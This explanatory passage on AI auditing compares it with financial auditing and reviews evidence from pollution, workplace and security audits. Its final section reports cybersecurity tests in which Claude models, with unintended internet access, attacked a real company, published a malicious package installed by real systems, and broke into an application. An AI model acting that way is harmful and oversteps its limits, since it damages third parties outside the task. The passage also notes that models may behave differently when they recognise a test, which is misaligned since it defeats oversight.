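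Instead of private auditors, New York will have an office in its Department of Financial Services that assesses developers, writes rules and charges them for its costs. Developers can't dismiss this office, but it is unclear whether it will have enough people who understand frontier models. The audit clause may also return. In May 2026 Senator Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a bill on third-party verification of developers' compliance. Smith Moses (2026) lists the bill as still in committee.

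California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lost an audit clause in 2025 in much the same way. The Assembly committee concluded that lawmakers were interested in audits but had no framework for deciding who may do them and by what standards. Illinois passed its audit requirement without such a framework.

### Whose rules the auditor applies

Suppose two developers test their models on the same set of cyberattack tasks, and both models complete 40 per cent. The first developer's framework forbids releasing a model that completes more than 20 per cent, and the second's sets the limit at 60. Both developers release their models. In Illinois, an auditor would have to report a material deviation by the first developer but not the second, although the models are equally dangerous and the first developer had set the stricter limit.

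An audit against a company's own framework can thus favour companies that commit to less. SB 315 limits this a little. A developer that weakens its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it may not make misleading statements about risk. But it doesn't have to mark what it changed, and Zhu's comparison of earlier frameworks suggests that readers will miss some of the weakened commitments. A developer whose first framework sets a threshold of 60 per cent doesn't have to justify it.

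There are still good reasons to audit developers against their own frameworks. Researchers don't agree on what score makes a model too dangerous, and a threshold that a legislature set in 2026 might make no sense by 2028. The developer's framework gives the auditor something definite to check. Without audits, a developer can also publish a strict framework, ignore it and still enjoy the good reputation. Audits of this kind are best at exposing that failure.

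An outside standard makes companies comparable, and if it includes a threshold, companies can't set their own. Local Law 144 prescribes the formula for measuring bias but sets no passing score. The AI Act requires providers to test against thresholds but lets them choose the numbers. In both cases lawmakers specified the method, which was easier to agree on, and left the company the hardest decision, which is what counts as passing. Industry experts also write many of the standards, so an outside standard isn't always as independent of the company as it looks.

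Two proposals from June 2026 would have the auditor judge the framework as well as compliance with it. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require large developers to hire a federally licensed organisation to assess twice a year whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate. Anthropic proposed that evaluators publish their own view of the risk and state whether they disagree with the developer's. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes both proposals.

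The auditor in the example could then report that the second developer had kept its promise and that the promise was too weak. Whether a promise is too weak is a matter of judgement, and another auditor might disagree. Developers would probably look for auditors whose judgement they liked, so a duty to assess adequacy needs stricter rules on who chooses the auditor than a duty to check compliance does. Until Illinois has such a duty, a customer who receives two clean audit reports should first compare the thresholds in the two frameworks.

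## How AI auditing compares with financial auditing

The Illinois law requires auditors of frontier developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where such standards exist. The accounting firm PwC, quoted in NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), advised policymakers to treat financial reporting as the "gold standard". PwC has a commercial interest in this view because it sells financial audits, but the comparison is useful because financial auditors have worked for decades on problems that AI auditors are only now facing, and their failures are well documented.

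### What a financial auditor does

Tarnholt's managers prepare yearly accounts, which state what the company earned, spent, owns and owes. They follow accounting rules that determine, for example, whether a sale belongs to December, when the customer ordered, or January, when the parcel arrived. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes these rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, recognises them as authoritative.

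The auditor first sets a materiality threshold, which is how large an error would have to be to affect investors' decisions. Many auditors start from about 5 per cent of profit before tax, so if Tarnholt's profit before tax is 4 million euros, the threshold is 200,000 euros. The auditor then concentrates on the areas where an error of that size is most likely, tests the controls there, examines a sample of transactions and asks the bank to confirm Tarnholt's balance.

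At the end, the auditor adds up the errors, estimates how many more there are in the untested transactions, and asks the managers to correct what they can. If the remaining errors come to less than 200,000 euros, the auditor will normally give the opinion that the accounts are fair "in all material respects". A smaller error can still be material because of what it conceals. A bribe of 20,000 euros would matter to most investors, as would an error of 5,000 euros that turned a loss into a profit.

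Larger companies listed in the United States also need a separate opinion on their internal controls over financial reporting. For example, a control might prevent the clerk who pays suppliers from adding new ones to the system. Managers assess the controls, and the auditor then gives an independent opinion. That opinion must be adverse if the auditor finds a "material weakness", meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to prevent or detect a material error.

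### Why the controls opinion is the closer comparison

The opinion on a company's accounts covers a past year, whereas people who rely on an AI audit mostly want to know what could still go wrong. The opinion on the company's controls is closer to what they need. A company can fail on controls even if its accounts are flawless, since a careful bookkeeper may have happened to catch every error. Similarly, a developer may keep its model weights on a poorly guarded server and never have had them stolen.

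The form of the controls opinion also suits AI because managers make a claim and the auditor examines it. Some commenters to NTIA proposed copying it directly. Under their proposal, listed companies that develop or use AI would assess their controls over AI risk each year, and an auditor would attest to the assessment.

The comparison with financial auditing works well for Tarnholt's refunds. If the five engineers who maintain the agent can switch off the approval screen without anyone noticing, an accountant would recognise a material weakness, whether or not anyone had done so.

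The comparison with financial auditing works less well for a frontier developer's claim that its safeguards would stop people from using a model to make a biological weapon. A financial auditor knows how large an error the controls are supposed to prevent, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for weapons advice. Financial auditors also get regular feedback on the controls from their work on the accounts. If they find an error of 300,000 euros that a company's controls missed, they have strong evidence of a weakness. Attacks with biological weapons are too rare to provide such feedback, so AI auditors have to rely on simulated attacks.

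The safeguards also differ. Financial controls consist mostly of people and ordinary software, and an auditor can follow a payment through them step by step. If the safeguard is a second AI model that screens requests, the auditor can't reliably trace its reasoning and has to try many requests to see what it blocks. The controls opinion is therefore a good template for auditing a developer's procedures, access rights and software limits, but a poor one for auditing how an AI model behaves.

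It also has a weakness that AI auditors should not copy. The opinion describes the controls only as they stand at the end of the financial year, so, like a SOC 2 Type I report, it can miss a failure that the company repaired earlier in the year.

### Ten features compared

| Feature | In financial auditing | In AI auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Settled criteria | Accounting rules cover nearly every item | Has them for narrow questions, such as impact ratios in hiring; could acquire more, one use at a time |
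| Common unit of measure | Money | Has one where the harm is financial; cannot have one for all harms |
| Built-in check | Double entry | Could acquire one for actions that leave a record elsewhere, such as payments; cannot for most conversations |
| Materiality | A sum of money, adjusted by judgement | Could acquire it for frequent, small harms; cannot use a total or an average for rare disasters |
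| Stability between audits | The accounts of a finished year stay the same unless the company corrects them | Cannot have it while systems keep changing; could limit each conclusion to stated conditions |
| Few adversaries | Mainly dishonest managers and staff | Cannot have this for a public system, because any user may attack it |
| Independence rules | US law bans many consulting services and makes the lead partner rotate after five years | Has some, in scattered laws and standards; could acquire a common set |
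| Liability | Investors can sue auditors, within limits that vary by country | Has little beyond contracts and general law; could acquire it by statute |
| Public overseer | The PCAOB in the United States, and similar bodies elsewhere | Has none; could acquire one |
| Legal duty to be audited | Covers listed companies and, in many countries, other large ones | Has it for a few groups, such as large platforms in the EU; could extend it |

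Legislatures could supply the last four features within a few years. The others depend on what auditors examine, and legislation can't make an AI system's conversations as easy to measure as a company's invoices.

Errors in financial accounts are all measured in euros, so the auditor can add an error in refunds to an error in the value of stock, and can give large items a higher chance of selection. If the auditor picks one euro from each million of Tarnholt's sales and examines the invoice it belongs to, any invoice of a million euros or more is certain to be in the sample. An AI auditor can't do the same with harm, because the log doesn't show which of the month's conversations did the most damage. Another model could sort them by likely harm, but the auditor would then have to test that model too.

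When Tarnholt refunds 340 euros, its double-entry bookkeeping records the sum twice, as a reduction in cash and as a reduction in sales. If somebody deletes one entry, the books no longer balance. This catches many mistakes, but not a fraudster who falsifies both entries to match. As with the agent's log, the stronger check is an outside record, such as the bank's. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, there is usually no outside record of what happened to the person who followed it.

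**Stability.** Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A finding about Tarnholt might be valid only while the agent uses the same model and the approval limit stays at 200 euros. Auditors would still examine slow-changing areas such as governance at intervals, review major releases and incidents as they occur, and leave fast changes to automatic monitoring. The bank would need a way to learn that a finding had lapsed, such as a status page that the auditor maintains.

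**Adversaries.** Financial auditors also face people who forge invoices and lie in interviews. But a customer might well get a refund out of Tarnholt's AI agent by wording a complaint cleverly, though the same wording couldn't change the company's accounts. Unlike a ledger, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

### One per cent of sales and one per cent of failures

Suppose Tarnholt recorded 600,000 euros of sales, or 1 per cent of the total, incorrectly. It overstated some entries by a total of 350,000 euros and understated others by 250,000, so the net error is 100,000 euros, half the auditor's threshold. If the mistakes were honest and spread across many small orders, the auditor could give a clean opinion even if Tarnholt corrected none of them. Investors would be unlikely to decide differently if profits were 3.9 million euros instead of 4 million.

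Suppose a developer's filter blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with making a poison. Out of 10,000 such requests, 100 get through, and the 9,900 blocked requests do not offset them. Perhaps 99 of the 100 answers contain only information available in any library, and one contains the step that a poisoner was missing. The failure rate would still be 1 per cent if all 100 answers were harmless.

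In symbols, a financial auditor checks whether

$$\left|\sum_i e_i\right| < M$$

where each error $e_i$ can be positive or negative and $M$ is the threshold. For the filter, the harms $h_i$ are never negative, and the more important condition is

$$\max_i h_i < H$$

where $H$ is the worst single harm that anyone is prepared to accept. A small average says little about the maximum.

The poisoner can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent, for 100 attempts and about 95 per cent for 300. Suspending users after a few blocked requests may therefore reduce the danger more than halving the filter's failure rate, provided that users can't easily open new accounts.

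Many AI errors are more like errors in sales. Tarnholt can add up what its agent overpays and compare the total with a limit. But if the agent pays one customer 60 euros too much and another 60 too little, Tarnholt's total is right even though the second customer has lost 60 euros. An auditor who cares about customers should count the two errors separately.

A workable materiality standard for AI would set a separate error limit for each level of severity. Tarnholt might accept errors of less than 50 euros in up to three of every 1,000 refunds, but no errors of more than 1,000 euros. An auditor can check the first limit by sampling refunds, but the second needs a cap in the payment software.

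### Enron and Wirecard

Even with settled rules and a common unit, financial auditors have missed large frauds. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron, and a dispute over the accounts would have put both fees at risk.

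Andersen had found some of the errors early. For 1997 it proposed corrections of 51 million dollars, but Enron refused to make them. Andersen approved the accounts anyway, on the grounds that the sum was immaterial compared with Enron's profit in a normal year. Enron's reported profit that year was only 105 million dollars, so the usual materiality threshold of 5 per cent of profit would have been about 5 million. An AI developer could similarly make a safeguard's failures look immaterial by comparing them with all the requests its model receives instead of only the dangerous ones.

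Andersen's staff also destroyed documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which NTIA describes as partly a response to Enron, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and introduced the auditor's opinion on controls.

In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that 1.9 billion euros of its cash, supposedly held in trust accounts in Asia, probably did not exist. According to the Financial Times, EY had relied for several years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, and had not asked the bank in Singapore directly whether the money was there. Double-entry bookkeeping did not expose the missing cash because Wirecard had also recorded invented sales that accounted for it.

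The Financial Times questioned Wirecard's accounts for years before the company collapsed. In 2019, Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists. In 2023, the country's overseer of auditors fined EY, Wirecard's auditor, 500,000 euros and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. When EY did the audits, German law capped an auditor's liability for negligence in auditing a listed company at 4 million euros. A country can therefore have both an overseer of auditors and a liability rule that do little to deter bad audits.

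Asking the bank would have exposed the fraud with little effort. An auditor of a frontier AI developer often has no comparable outside source, because nearly all the evidence of what a model did inside the company is on the company's own computers.

### The expectation gap

Financial auditors give only reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Many people take an auditor's signature as a promise that the company is honest and will survive. Accountants call this difference the expectation gap.

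In 1993, Brenda Porter, a New Zealand accounting researcher, surveyed the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what it thinks they deliver. She attributed half the gap to auditing standards that don't require auditors to meet reasonable expectations. She attributed about a third to unreasonable expectations, such as that auditors check every transaction, and 16 per cent to auditors failing to meet the standards.

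All of this can happen with an AI audit. A customer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 badge on Tarnholt's website may assume that the agent's answers are correct, which no certificate can guarantee. The customer might more reasonably expect someone outside Tarnholt to have tested the agent, but the standard doesn't require it. And an auditor who was supposed to read the agent's logs may not have done so.

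Each part needs a different remedy. Plainer reports can correct unreasonable expectations, and inspections can expose poor work, but if a standard requires too little, only a better standard will help. American auditors changed their standards under public pressure in 1988, adopting new ones that included a clearer duty to plan each audit to detect material fraud. Weak standards probably account for an even larger share of the gap in AI auditing than Porter found in financial auditing, because so many AI standards let the audited company set the limits.

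### What the inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors check whether the evidence in auditors' files supports the audit opinion. Their most serious finding is a Part I.A deficiency, meaning the auditor signed the opinion without enough suitable evidence. Jha (2026) gives the latest results, from 780 audits at 143 firms, in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*.

| Firms inspected | Audits with a Part I.A deficiency, 2024 | 2025 |
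|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

The rate for all firms had been 46 per cent in 2023. These figures don't show how common bad audits are, because inspectors choose most files by risk and only some at random (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). Audits of stockbrokers, which the PCAOB inspects separately, had much worse results. Inspectors found faults of some kind in 66 per cent of them in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

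A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) notes that only one of 312 inspected audits led a company to correct its published accounts. Those 312 appear to be the audits inspected at the six largest firms, where inspectors found 39 deficient audits. The centre represents the audit profession, and its argument is only partly convincing, because a company corrects its accounts when someone discovers an error, and an auditor who gathered too little evidence was less likely to discover one.

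It is also unclear whether the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. If the trend since 2022 had continued, their rate would have been 17 per cent instead of 8. The post points out that the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff, and that firms can challenge findings before publication in a procedure the public never sees. It describes its suspicion as speculative.

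The figures for other firms, which appeared after the post, don't fully fit either explanation. Political favour towards the Big Four would not explain why the rate at smaller American firms fell from 52 to 18 per cent. General leniency might explain that fall, but it should also have lowered the rate for foreign members of the global networks. EY credits a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff, and the PCAOB's chairman says his staff are still working out the causes.

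Older figures are also a reason for caution. The Big Four's rate was 12 per cent in 2020 and 26 per cent in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The quality of work at four such large firms is unlikely to have halved in two years and then tripled in the next three, so some of the change probably comes from which files the inspectors chose and how strictly they judged them.

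The PCAOB also keeps a register of audit firms. On 6 November 2026 it announced that it had sent 97 of them a "Notice of Delinquency and Impending Withdrawal". The procedure is for firms that have filed no annual report and paid no fee for at least two years in a row, often because they no longer exist. The PCAOB (2024) introduced it after counting 80 such firms. The 97 firms have 60 days to respond, so the PCAOB had not yet removed them under these notices in early December. According to Accounting Today, 60 per cent of registered firms did none of the audits that the PCAOB oversees, so being on the register is as weak a sign of a firm's skill as being on California's register of AI auditors will be.

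### Who discovers fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. According to the 2007 version of the paper, auditors revealed 14 per cent of the frauds, the SEC 6 per cent, employees 19 per cent, industry regulators 16 per cent and the media 14 per cent. People whose job included finding fraud discovered 35 per cent of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and slightly more than half afterwards.

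These shares probably understate what auditors achieve. If an auditor makes a company correct a false figure before publication, there is no scandal for researchers to count. The prospect of an audit may also deter some managers from cheating. On the other hand, the study could not include undiscovered frauds.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) counts a different kind of fraud, mostly cases of staff stealing from or cheating their employers. Its latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. According to a summary in Folsom Local News, *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), tips led to the discovery of 43 per cent of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

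Internal audit came second, at roughly a third of that share, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. External auditors must therefore have found fewer than about 15 per cent. Their share in the 2024 edition was 3 per cent. External auditors were not looking for most of these thefts, which helps explain their low share. The median loss was 104,000 dollars, far too little to be material at a large company.

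AI auditors should expect something similar. Tarnholt's refund approvers see the agent's mistakes every day, while an auditor visits once a year, so one of the most useful things an auditor can do is test whether staff can report what they see. The auditor could ask several approvers separately whom they would tell about a suspicious refund, send a trial report through the official channel, and find out what happened to the last person who complained.

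### An overseer for AI auditors

No organization yet oversees AI auditors the way the PCAOB oversees financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors". The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could punish bad auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of the number and quality of AI audits. Commenters quoted by NTIA suggested similar boards that would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest.

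In Illinois, such a body could review the file supporting an auditor's conclusion that a developer has "substantially complied" with the law. Suppose the developer commits in its framework to giving only 40 people access to the model weights. If the file contains the developer's policy but no list of accounts from the servers, the inspector would record a deficiency because the auditor lacked evidence for the conclusion, even if the weights were safe.

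An oversight body for AI auditors would have no settled standards to enforce, whereas the PCAOB was able to adopt the auditing profession's existing standards as interim rules in 2003. The AI body would have to begin with more basic questions, such as whether auditors did the tests they reported, kept the evidence and were independent of the client. It could answer these without agreement on what makes a model safe, and the allegations about Delve's audit firms concern the same questions.

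Critics could also argue that a new institution is excessive for the few companies that build frontier models. If Illinois produces ten audits a year, one more deficient audit would raise the deficiency rate by ten percentage points, so yearly rates would mean little. However, the body could inspect all ten audits and publish its findings on each, which would tell readers more. Finding inspectors would be harder, because the people best able to judge an audit of a frontier developer mostly work for developers or their auditors, and the body would have to keep them away from files that involve their recent employers.

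Slow rulemaking is a more serious problem. The PCAOB adopted a new standard on audit firms' quality control in May 2024 and was still amending it in September 2026. Frontier developers released several generations of models in that time. The government could require its approval only for lasting principles, such as independence and the duty to keep evidence, and let the standards body change its technical guidance on its own. That would be faster, but it would give the industry's experts more influence over the details.

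An overseer would also see secrets from several competing developers, which would make it an attractive target for spies. Its inspectors could work on site, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. Working on site would slow them down, though probably not much if they had only ten audits to inspect.

The PCAOB's recent history is the best argument against relying too heavily on such a body. The SEC controls its budget and appoints its board, and in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, although the Senate removed that provision. The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions that year, 27 per cent fewer than in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. A government that wanted less scrutiny of AI companies could weaken an AI overseer in similar ways, and an overseer that depended on those companies for money might be no stricter.

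An AI overseer would have some protection if its board members served fixed terms and developers had to pay a levy to fund it. It should also have to publish every finding that it drops or softens after an auditor objects, and explain why. The PCAOB's procedure keeps these changes and the reasons for them confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the Big Four's audits improved so much in 2025.

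## Whether audits reduce incidents

The PCAOB's figures measure how well auditors do their work. Tarnholt's bank is more interested in whether an audited agent pays out less money by mistake. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study comparing later incidents at companies with and without an AI audit, or with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Research on ISO/IEC 42001 is at an earlier stage. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), from Ben-Gurion University, presents a method for using audit evidence to identify which parts of an AI-controlled machine need closer technical attention. The researchers tried it on the management system of a fictional autonomous fleet, so the trial could not show whether the method prevents accidents.

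### Finding faults and preventing harm

Better evidence supports a weaker claim, that audits find faults which people then fix. Verma and colleagues mention Twitter's photo cropping and the Dutch government's checks on student grants. Twitter dropped its automatic cropping after tests confirmed that it slightly favoured white people's faces. The Dutch government apologised after an investigation found that its fraud checks had singled out students with a migration background. In both cases, users or journalists had complained first, so the tests and the investigation confirmed harm that had already happened.

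*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) also reports that quick, inexpensive assessments of thirteen AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region led to workable fixes at an early stage. The developers showed goodwill but had nothing to gain from it. The paper describes its authors' own work, and its first author is president of an association of algorithmic auditors. Some audits, including one in the paper, are never released, so published examples are not a fair sample of all audits.

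Fixing a fault does not necessarily prevent an incident. Suppose an auditor finds 40 ways to trick a company's AI agent into paying a refund, and the company blocks 39 of them. A thief who knows the remaining one can steal as much as before. Some of the 39 may also have been so obscure that no customer would ever have found them.

An audit could even make matters worse by reassuring people too much. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of software that courts use to interpret mixed DNA samples. It finds that an audit can arguably comply with the relevant standard without achieving the standard's intended goals, and still lend the software credibility. If Tarnholt's bank stopped checking refunds because it had seen a certificate, errors it used to catch would reach customers.

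### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The most informative experiment on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants likely to pollute must have an outside firm measure their emissions three times a year and report the results to the state's pollution regulator. Originally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned 233 plants to a new auditing system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, a lottery matched auditors with plants, and each auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements without telling auditors which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

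Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some tests. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the true figure was 59 per cent according to the repeat measurements.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so lack of skill cannot explain the false reports.

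The plants also polluted less. Emissions fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), or 28 per cent according to a summary of the study. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off electricity or water to almost 10 per cent of plants, at least temporarily. Water pollution, one of the regulator's priorities, fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while air pollution fell by only 0.05.

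A lottery decided which plants took part in the new system, so cleaner plants could not opt into it. But every plant in the experiment had an audit, so the result shows that honest audits work better than dishonest ones, not how much a dishonest audit achieves compared with none. The researchers also changed several things at once, so a government that copied only the payment pool, without the repeat measurements, might see a much smaller effect.

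### Workplace inspections in the United States

Studies of workplace safety inspections come closer to comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian firms that had received a random inspection with 409 similar firms that had not. Relative to the comparison firms, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 2 to 18 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent.

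The study was not quite an experiment, despite the word "randomized" in its title. The researchers did not have the list from which inspectors had drawn the firms, so they had to find their own comparison firms. They showed that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the US Department of Labor's review of the study, rates the evidence as moderate.

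The same three researchers later studied a real lottery, which the federal safety agency, OSHA, used between 2001 and 2010 to choose which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect. According to Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the study, the chosen workplaces had 3 per cent fewer injuries that kept somebody off work than the others did, over the inspection year and the next three. Inspectors visited only about 80 per cent of the chosen workplaces, so the effect of an actual visit was about 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per workplace. The p-value was 0.07, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5 per cent.

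The published version reports a larger effect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. Part of the difference may come from workplaces that lost the lottery but had an inspection anyway. About 24 per cent of them did within three years, which makes the two groups more alike. A rough correction divides the 3 per cent by the real difference in inspections:

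$$\frac{3\%}{0.80-0.24} \approx 5.4\%$$

The longer period and other choices in the analysis presumably explain the rest. An effect between 4 and 9 per cent seems a fair estimate. OSHA spends an average of $3,400 per inspection, so even a 4 per cent effect looks like good value.

Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it expected an inspection to prevent the most. Certification bodies can't choose whom to audit this way, because they audit whoever applies.

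### Safety certificates and injuries

OHSAS 18001 is more similar to ISO/IEC 42001. It was a standard for managing health and safety at work, since replaced by ISO 45001, and companies earned a certificate by having an outside body audit their management system.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined records from certification bodies with official American injury data. They compared the change at certified workplaces with the change at similar uncertified ones, and estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent. BSI, which sells certification, says the research covered roughly 300 certified workplaces and "conclusively" proved the benefits of certification. That overstates the evidence, because certification and safety improvements can have a shared cause. For example, a company might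 hire a better safety manager, who then replaces the old machines and also applies for a certificate. The estimated effect of certification would then include the effect of the new machines.

Viswanathan and colleagues found that workplaces that chose OHSAS 18001 certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of certification, so the researchers looked at changes over time.

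The selection effect was reversed in Spain. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,898 certified firms with 3,249 uncertified ones and found only a loose connection between certification and safety.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
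| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The only statistically significant difference was in deaths, where the certified firms' rate was almost 13 times as high. Certification is unlikely to have caused this, since it was more common in dangerous industries. The comparison also did not follow firms from before certification to after it, so it cannot show whether certification changed their death rates.

The American and Spanish findings can both be true if dangerous industries certify more often but the safer firms within each industry are the ones that apply. Something similar is likely with AI, since customers press hardest for certificates where a failure would be expensive, and careful companies can earn them most easily. A raw comparison of incidents could therefore make ISO/IEC 42001 look useless or highly effective, depending on which effect is stronger.

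Smaller studies are inconclusive. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues review earlier research, including a study of 149 Spanish firms in which accidents fell after certification and a study of six Iranian companies that found no significant effect. *Enhancing OSH Performance* used data on 100 organisations and found lower injury rates among those certified to ISO 45001, but the kind of company that seeks certification could also explain the difference.

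### Security certificates and audits of financial controls

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has five basic protections against common cyberattacks, including prompt software updates and limits on user accounts. The British government says that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. That difference is far larger than any effect in the workplace studies, but the controls may not explain all of it, because organisations that install updates promptly may also train their staff and keep better backups. Measuring the effect of the controls would require a before-and-after comparison like the one the American researchers made for injuries. The same kind of evidence would be needed to show that ISO/IEC 27001 certificates prevent breaches.

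In 2018, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson compared American hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records with hospitals that did not. The standards included protecting patients' data. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose in the short term and fell later. The early rise may mean that the hospitals had started to notice accidents they used to miss.

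From late 2004, American listed companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares had to have an auditor examine their financial controls, while smaller companies could wait. Albert Nagy found in 2010 that companies subject to the requirement were less likely to publish materially wrong accounts. The comparison is useful because companies had little choice about whether their controls were audited, but large and small companies also differ in other ways.

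These audits still missed many control weaknesses. In 2012, Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had disclosed the weakness at the time of the error.

### Does the evidence carry over to AI?

Each of these results depends on features that an AI audit may lack.

| Evidence | What probably made it work | Is it present in AI auditing? |
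|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's pollution audits | A lottery, a payment pool, repeat measurements and a regulator that could close plants | Hardly at all. Companies usually choose and pay the auditor, and nobody repeats the tests. |
| OSHA inspections | The inspector chose the workplace, gave no warning and could propose fines | Not in certification. Regulators have some of these powers over large platforms and high-risk systems in the EU. |
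| OHSAS 18001 | Yearly outside checks, aimed at harms that every employer recognises and counts | In part. ISO/IEC 42001 has yearly checks, but each company decides which errors to count and how many to accept. |
| Cyber Essentials | Specific technical measures against common attacks | In AIUC-1 more than in ISO/IEC 42001. Attacks on AI agents also change faster. |
| Audits of financial controls | A legal duty, settled accounting rules and an overseer | Illinois will impose a duty on a few developers from 2028, without the other two. |

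The OHSAS result makes it plausible that ISO/IEC 42001 has a benefit, especially at companies that use the management system in their daily work. But the 20 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to AI, because employers had decades of experience preventing falls and burns before they sought certification, while nobody has a proven way to prevent new forms of manipulation from working on a language model.

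### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In 2026, Anthropic, which almost certainly held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, had serious incidents during its safety tests. The tests required a model to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

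Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic later discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused another such incident in January 2026, which brought the total to four.

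Schellman had certified Anthropic's management system by January 2025, and such certificates normally last three years. Nothing public suggests that Schellman had suspended it. Whether the certificate covered these tests is unknown. If it covered only the products that customers buy, the auditors had no reason to examine an outside firm's environment for testing unreleased models. If it also covered model development, the controls on testing and on dividing responsibilities with suppliers were relevant, since the misunderstanding with Irregular was about how responsibilities were divided.

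Even with the right scope, an auditor could easily have missed the open connection. Both companies believed that the environment was sealed, so the documents and interviews would have been consistent. But asking an engineer to load an ordinary web page from inside the environment would have tested this directly and given an answer within minutes.

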